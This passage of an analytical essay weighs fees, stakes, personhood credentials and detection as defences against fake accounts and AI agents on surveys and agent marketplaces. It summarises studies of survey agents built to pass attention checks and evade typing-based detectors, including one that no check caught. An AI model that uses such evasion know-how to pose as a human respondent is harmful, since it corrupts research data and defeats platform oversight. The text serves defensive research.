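There is no comparable index for personhood credentials. Ohlhaver and colleagues mention 2023 reports that sellers in China offered World ID verifications from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, allegedly for $30 at one point. If that figure is right, buying a credential for a single $20 reward would lose money. But the buyer can use the same credential under a new name on every service. The buyer could collect $200 from ten platforms that each pay $20, so a platform cannot tell whether it is safe by looking only at its own reward.

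### When one person runs many agents

A developer may have good reasons to run 200 agents for 200 clients. A limit of one account per person would shut out 199 of those agents, so a marketplace for agents needs to limit something else.

A marketplace could let a person register many agents under the same code. It still wouldn't know who the principal is, but it would know which agents belong together. It could then pay them one sign-up bonus, give them one vote and avoid comparing their reports with each other. It could also stop a seller's agents from bidding on the seller's own goods, as Adler and colleagues suggest.

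A site could also cap the number of separate accounts without linking them. It might allow each person three, so they can keep work and private life apart. This is better for privacy but unsafe for some markets, because the attack on the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction needs only two names. A generous cap also makes rented credentials more valuable. If each person could register ten agents and each agent earned a $20 bonus, a credential rented for $5 would bring in $200. Bonuses should therefore go to principals, not agents.

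Linking agents also allows shared liability. Suppose a principal has 50 agents that each earn $100 a month, and one of them could steal $500. Suspending only that agent would cost the principal $100 a month, while suspending all 50 would cost $5,000 a month. But one faulty agent could then close down an honest business, so a short suspension or a fine may be more sensible for a first offence.

A dishonest principal can avoid shared liability by renting 50 credentials and putting one agent on each. A theft then costs the principal one agent's income and $5 to rent another credential, while the suspension falls on the credential's owner, who may never have used the marketplace. The rental price therefore limits how far shared liability can deter theft.

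Agents can also carry a delegated credential, which shows that a verified person authorised them. Adler and colleagues think this could work even if it were voluntary, because well-behaved principals would want to verify their agents and clients would become suspicious of unverified ones. That reasoning is weaker if a bad principal can look respectable for $5. A cheated client also cannot sue a principal known only by a code, so larger transactions may require the principal's legal identity.

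A limit of one account per person does not suit companies well. A firm with 500 employees might use their credentials to open 500 accounts, while a sole trader could open only one. Limiting companies by business registration number would probably work better.

### Exclusion, privacy and the issuer's power

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures cited by Adler and colleagues, so a system based on passports or national IDs would exclude many of them. Refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep a credential. Biometric scans could reach nearly everyone. Adler and colleagues recommend having several kinds of issuer and keeping basic services open to people without credentials. But each additional issuer may let some people open an extra account, and a platform that reserves its rewards for verified people still excludes others from something valuable.

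The privacy objection is partly about what issuers collect. People cannot replace an iris after a leak, and several governments have restricted Worldcoin's data collection, though some have since lifted their restrictions. Issuers can reply that they need not keep the original scan and that the cryptography prevents them from tracking anyone's activity. This reply addresses tracking through the credential better than it addresses the collection of body scans. The cryptography also does not prevent ordinary tracking through web browsers, and a dishonest service could use the check as a pretext to ask for a photograph of someone's passport.

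Privacy makes lost credentials harder to replace. If an issuer keeps no record of who holds which credential, it cannot tell which one to cancel when a user loses her phone. If it gave her a new one anyway, she could collect several by falsely reporting losses. Short expiry dates are a reasonable compromise, because she would only have to wait for the next renewal.

The issuer's power is the most difficult problem. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents, and others might dismiss people without credentials as bots. A dishonest issuer could also create credentials for people who do not exist, so the issuer and its friends could easily get extra identities. Adler and colleagues propose outside audits, open-source software and competition between issuers. These would help, but a platform would still have to trust the issuers it accepts.

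### Verified people can still do bad work

A personhood check establishes that an account holder is a distinct human, but not that they do good work or do it themselves. A verified seller can take a buyer's money and deliver rubbish, and a verified researcher can submit a hundred AI-written reports to a bug bounty program in a day.

Limiting each person to one account is more useful when the number of people matters, as in a vote. Even then, people's votes may not be independent if their agents all run on the same model.

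## Is it better to price fakes or to detect them?

A platform usually has to do both. A penalty deters fraud only if the platform sometimes catches people, and catching an account achieves little if its owner has nothing to lose. Fraud stops being profitable when

chance of being caught × loss on being caught > gain.

Suppose a fraud would bring in $10 and the platform catches one fake in five. The cheat must then have at least $50 at risk, because 20% of $50 is $10. If the platform caught half of all fakes, $20 would be enough, but if it caught only one in twenty, the amount would rise to $200.

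When accounts are disposable, a ban costs the owner only what the account holds. An account with a $15 stake, $10 in unpaid earnings and a reputation worth $25 in future profits has $50 at risk. An account that cost 50 cents and has already collected its $10 has 50 cents at risk, so a 20% chance of a ban costs its owner an average of 10 cents. Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, an industry opinion piece, argues that survey cheats have little to gain and a lot to lose, because they forfeit their earnings and end up on blacklists across platforms. Those penalties may deter a person with one identity, but not a principal who can cheaply buy another.

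The expected penalty for a fake is the amount at stake multiplied by the chance of being caught. With $10 at stake and a 20% catch rate, that penalty is $2, enough to cancel out a $2 gain from faking. Doubling either the stake or the catch rate raises it to $4, and doubling both raises it to $8. A non-refundable fee works without detection, but honest participants pay it too.

### How well detection works on surveys

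The best measurements come from paid online surveys, where researchers can compare AI agents with people they have watched answering in person.

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent that takes surveys while posing as a person of a given age, income and education. It remembers its earlier answers and makes more spelling mistakes when its persona has less schooling. It passed standard attention checks in 99.8% of 6,000 trials. Another common test uses tasks that are easy for AI but hard for people, such as reciting the US Constitution, and the agent declined 97.7% of them. Completing a survey that paid $1.50 cost about 5 cents.

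To save time, Westwood generated most of these answers without the part of the software that imitates human typing and mouse movements. The trials therefore show that the content of an answer no longer shows that a human wrote it, but they provide less evidence about how the agent would perform if a platform monitored its typing.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 checks on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that caught many agents but few people. The most effective one flagged typing that was too fast, too even or done with too few keystrokes. Together, the five checks flagged 2.4% of the people and every commercial agent that had simple instructions to avoid detection. They also caught six agents built to evade detection by outside experts who had not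 seen the survey. They did worse when a person helped the agent, and caught one such combination only two thirds of the time.

One expert, who knew all the tests and could practise on the survey, had an agent that the checks never caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, conclude that "simple economics" protects surveys from such agents for now. In effect, the checks worked as a price. But the same agent would make a profit on a task that paid $10, and running costs are falling. They also point out that cheats can learn what to avoid from every published set of tests. A fee or a stake doesn't have this weakness, because it still costs attackers money after they have read the rules.

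Checks based only on the text do much worse. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, had agents imitate real respondents to three surveys from before 2020. When the researchers allowed detectors to flag 1% of genuine respondents, the best existing ones caught an average of 4.5% of the agents. A new method caught 15.5% by analyzing all of a respondent's answers together. Agents tended to write answers of similar length and to fill in optional questions that people skip. The test was demanding because each agent worked from a profile of the person it was imitating.

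Many platforms have little text to check. In one dataset from *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026), an AI-text detector could not process 47 of 81 responses because they were too short. Most product reviews would also be too short.

### Figures from companies with something to sell

Outside surveys, most recent figures come from companies that sell detection, and alarming numbers help their sales.

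- Resemble AI tested six widely used tools on agents built to hide their automation. It reported that they caught between 3.1% and 14.8%, while its own product caught at least 98.8%. According to Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, it published neither the sample size nor how often its product mistakes people for agents. Without that second number, the 98.8% means little, since a tool that flagged every visitor would catch 100%.
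- DataDome sent ten test bots to 21,491 websites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten through (Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*).
- Cequence counted 414,210 visits to one marketplace in a week from software using the name of a popular AI agent. It was really trying out stolen passwords. Cequence also found a genuine agent posing as an ordinary desktop browser at a telecoms company. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, explains that a browser update gave it away. Customers took two weeks to install the update, but almost all of this traffic switched within 48 hours.
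- Arkose Labs reported that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions carried no verified identity. One agent, Instinct, looked risky in 96.8% of its sessions, though Arkose linked none of them to an attack (Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*).

Companies that sell access to survey respondents have the opposite interest. A study funded by one of them, Prolific, flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably AI, and about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific's detector had made no mistakes on 125 AI responses and 124 human ones. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports Westwood's objection that outsiders cannot test the detector. The human sample was also so small that a detector wrongly flagging 2% of people would have about an 8% chance of making no mistakes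 on it.

The Instinct and Cequence cases also suggest that "Is this an AI?" is often the wrong question. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research in which apparent survey bots turned out to be people abroad, answering for money in a language they barely spoke. The operator of a marketplace for agents expects its members to be software and needs to know which of them share a principal. Tracing their funding, as Xiong and colleagues did, is one imperfect way to find out.

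### When most of the flagged users are honest

Suppose a platform uses the better detector from Wang and colleagues' study, which flags 15.5% of fakes and 1% of honest users. What happens among 10,000 users depends on how many are fake:

| | 1% are fake | 30% are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 16 of 100 | 465 of 3,000 |
| Honest users flagged | 99 of 9,900 | 70 of 7,000 |
| Share of flagged users who are honest | 86% | 13% |

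Banning everyone the detector flags works reasonably well when fakes are common, but mostly harms honest people when fakes are rare. The share of fakes can change quickly. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that received 32 responses in its first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had written most of them.

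The same problem affects real measurements. The checks flagged 12 of 200 respondents on Prolific, the lowest rate among the seven platforms that Zhang and colleagues tested. If the checks flag 2.4% of people and all agents, about five of those 12 were human. Prolific's rate was close enough to the in-person group's that all 12 could have been human.

Stakes make false flags more expensive for honest users. To deter a $10 fraud with a 15.5% catch rate, the platform needs about $65 at risk. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest users, they lose an average of 65 cents per honest user. Adjusting the detector to catch 27.7% of fakes would cut the stake to $36, but it would also flag 5% of honest users and raise their average loss to $1.81. A platform that takes money from the accounts it flags should therefore prefer a detector that rarely flags honest users over one that catches more fakes.

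### Attackers who can afford the price

A stake costs very little if nobody catches the cheater. At 5% annual interest, locking up $50 for a month costs 21 cents, so a well-funded principal could run 1,000 staked accounts for about $208 a month. In the slides for their study of e-mail puzzles, Laurie and Clayton likewise concluded that some spammers earned enough per sale to buy the computers needed to solve the puzzles.

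A rich attacker who can afford many stakes still loses money on average if the expected penalty on each account is larger than the gain, and opening a thousand accounts multiplies that loss by a thousand. However, money may lower the chance of being caught, for example when other members judge misconduct and the attacker can buy enough accounts to outvote them. A platform with this problem should rely on evaluators it chooses itself, or charge a nonrefundable fee.

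Somebody who is willing to lose money is harder to deter. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, each with about 1,600 respondents. Adding between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead. Even if each fake respondent forfeited a $50 stake, 52 would cost only $2,600, which a political campaign or a foreign government could easily pay. The University of Cambridge researchers found that the price of a fake account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp before national elections. They attribute this to demand from influence operations, which an extra 11 cents for a Telegram account would not deter.

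The best defense is to combine the price with random selection. If a pollster picks 1,600 people from a panel of 100,000, an attacker needs about 3,250 accounts to expect 52 places in the sample. At $50 each, the attacker would have to lock up over $160,000, and thousands of new accounts are easier to notice than 52. Political manipulation becomes more expensive but is still possible, so polls and votes still need identity checks.

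### Honest people who cannot

A $50 stake is 69 hours' pay at $0.72 an hour, the median Indonesian wage used in the study of Idena. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) points out that a flat tax on messages can block valuable ones while letting harmful ones through. Daily averages can also understate how many legitimate senders would be affected. According to Laurie and Clayton's slides, only 1.6% of legitimate machines sent more than 250 e-mails a day, but 13% exceeded the equivalent hourly rate of about 11, because people send their mail in bursts.

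A platform can let newcomers build up a stake from their earnings, as Idena did by locking 20% of each reward. A newcomer who leaves $5 from each job with the platform has $50 at risk after ten jobs. While the stake is small, the platform can offer only jobs where cheating would gain little. If the platform catches 20% of cheating, $10 at risk is enough to deter a gain of $2.

Detection excludes people too. Westwood warns that harder tests may screen out people with less education or whose first language is not English. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect undocumented workers and political minorities to be among those most likely to refuse biometric checks.

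### Who judges, and who keeps the money?

Somebody has to decide when a member forfeits a stake, and whoever decides may also keep the money, as with e-mail bonds.

Objective tests, such as a rule that the delivered program must run, avoid many disputes. For other cases, a good appeals process may be worth its cost. Suppose appeals clear 90% of the honest users in the $65 example and, by mistake, 10% of the cheats. The platform then needs users to put about $72 at risk instead of $65, but the average loss to honest users falls from 65 cents to 7. Detection without stakes also needs a judge, since a ban can destroy an honest seller's livelihood.

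The conflict of interest is worse when the operator earns money from the activity it is supposed to police. Internal documents seen by Reuters show that Meta banned advertisers it suspected of fraud only if its systems were at least 95% certain (*Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, The Pulitzer Prizes). When its systems were less certain, Meta charged the suspects more in its advertising auctions, which it called "penalty bids".

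Charging suspected scammers more to advertise, as Meta does through "penalty bids", is in principle a reasonable response to uncertainty. If Meta banned five advertisers that each had an 80% chance of being fraudulent, it would expect to ban one honest advertiser. A higher price discourages all five without shutting anybody out. But Meta keeps the extra money while the victims bear the losses. According to one document, its annual revenue from higher-risk scam advertisements was about $7 billion. According to another, the team vetting advertisers could not take action that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that this was not a hard limit and that the documents gave a selective view. He also said that after penalty bids began, tests found fewer reports of scams and slightly lower advertising revenue.

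Giving the penalties to victims, or destroying them as Ethereum does, would not remove the operator's gain from tolerating fraud. That gain affects detection as much as pricing. According to the documents, Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some big spenders collected more than 500 strikes. An operator with this conflict of interest needs outside auditors or legal liability whether it prices fakes or detects them.

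### How the defences compare

| Defence | What it makes costly | Whom it burdens | What it assumes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable fee | Every account or submission | Everyone, especially poor newcomers | Honest people can afford a fee that stops cheats | Theory; no public before-and-after figures |
| Deposit | Submissions that are likely to fail | Honest people who misjudge their own work | Submitters know their chances and the judge is fair | Theory, and one experiment on deceptive advertising |
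| Stake | Misconduct that the platform can prove | Honest members with little capital | The platform catches enough cheats | Models; Idena's change of rules coincided with a fall in its token |
| Payment-backed trust | Looking trustworthy to a stranger | New buyers and sellers | The attacker does not own the sellers a buyer already uses | A proof, and attack costs calculated from real payments |
| Proportional rewards | Nothing directly, but splitting brings no gain | Small contributors | Contributions are expensive to fake | Proofs; Michael Smith's streams show what happens when the assumption fails |
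| Spot checks | Careless or false reports | The platform, which pays the evaluators | Somebody can establish the truth | Proofs, and three years of use in a large class |
| One account per person | Each extra identity | People without documents or unwilling to be scanned | Issuers are honest and few people rent out credentials | Idena's detailed record, mostly of failure |
| Detection | Imitating an honest user | Honest users flagged by mistake | Attackers don't know the tests | Good independent tests for surveys; elsewhere mostly sellers' figures |

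### Tiny payments, high-value work and open participation

The median x402 payment is one cent, so no platform can afford to have a person review each one. Percentage fees and payment-backed ratings suit this kind of trade because nobody has to decide whether each transaction is genuine. Automatic detection is also useful for cleaning up statistics, where a mistake lowers a total but takes no money from the payer. If a platform pays rewards for small transactions, it can pay them monthly and check a sample of each account's activity first, so that an account that fakes transactions risks losing a month's rewards instead of one cent.

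For high-value work, the platform can afford careful checks, which reduce the stake it needs from sellers. If a seller could gain $500 by delivering bad work and the evaluator catches 80% of such cases, the seller needs $625 at risk. If the platform holds the $500 payment in escrow until the evaluator has finished, the seller has to stake only the remaining $125.

Open surveys, public votes and volunteer projects lose much of their value if people have to pay to take part, and their attackers may not care about profit. Limits on accounts per person, random selection and detection all have weaknesses, but they suit these projects better than charging does. Since many of the people flagged will be honest, a flag should lead to a second check before anyone loses a vote or an account.
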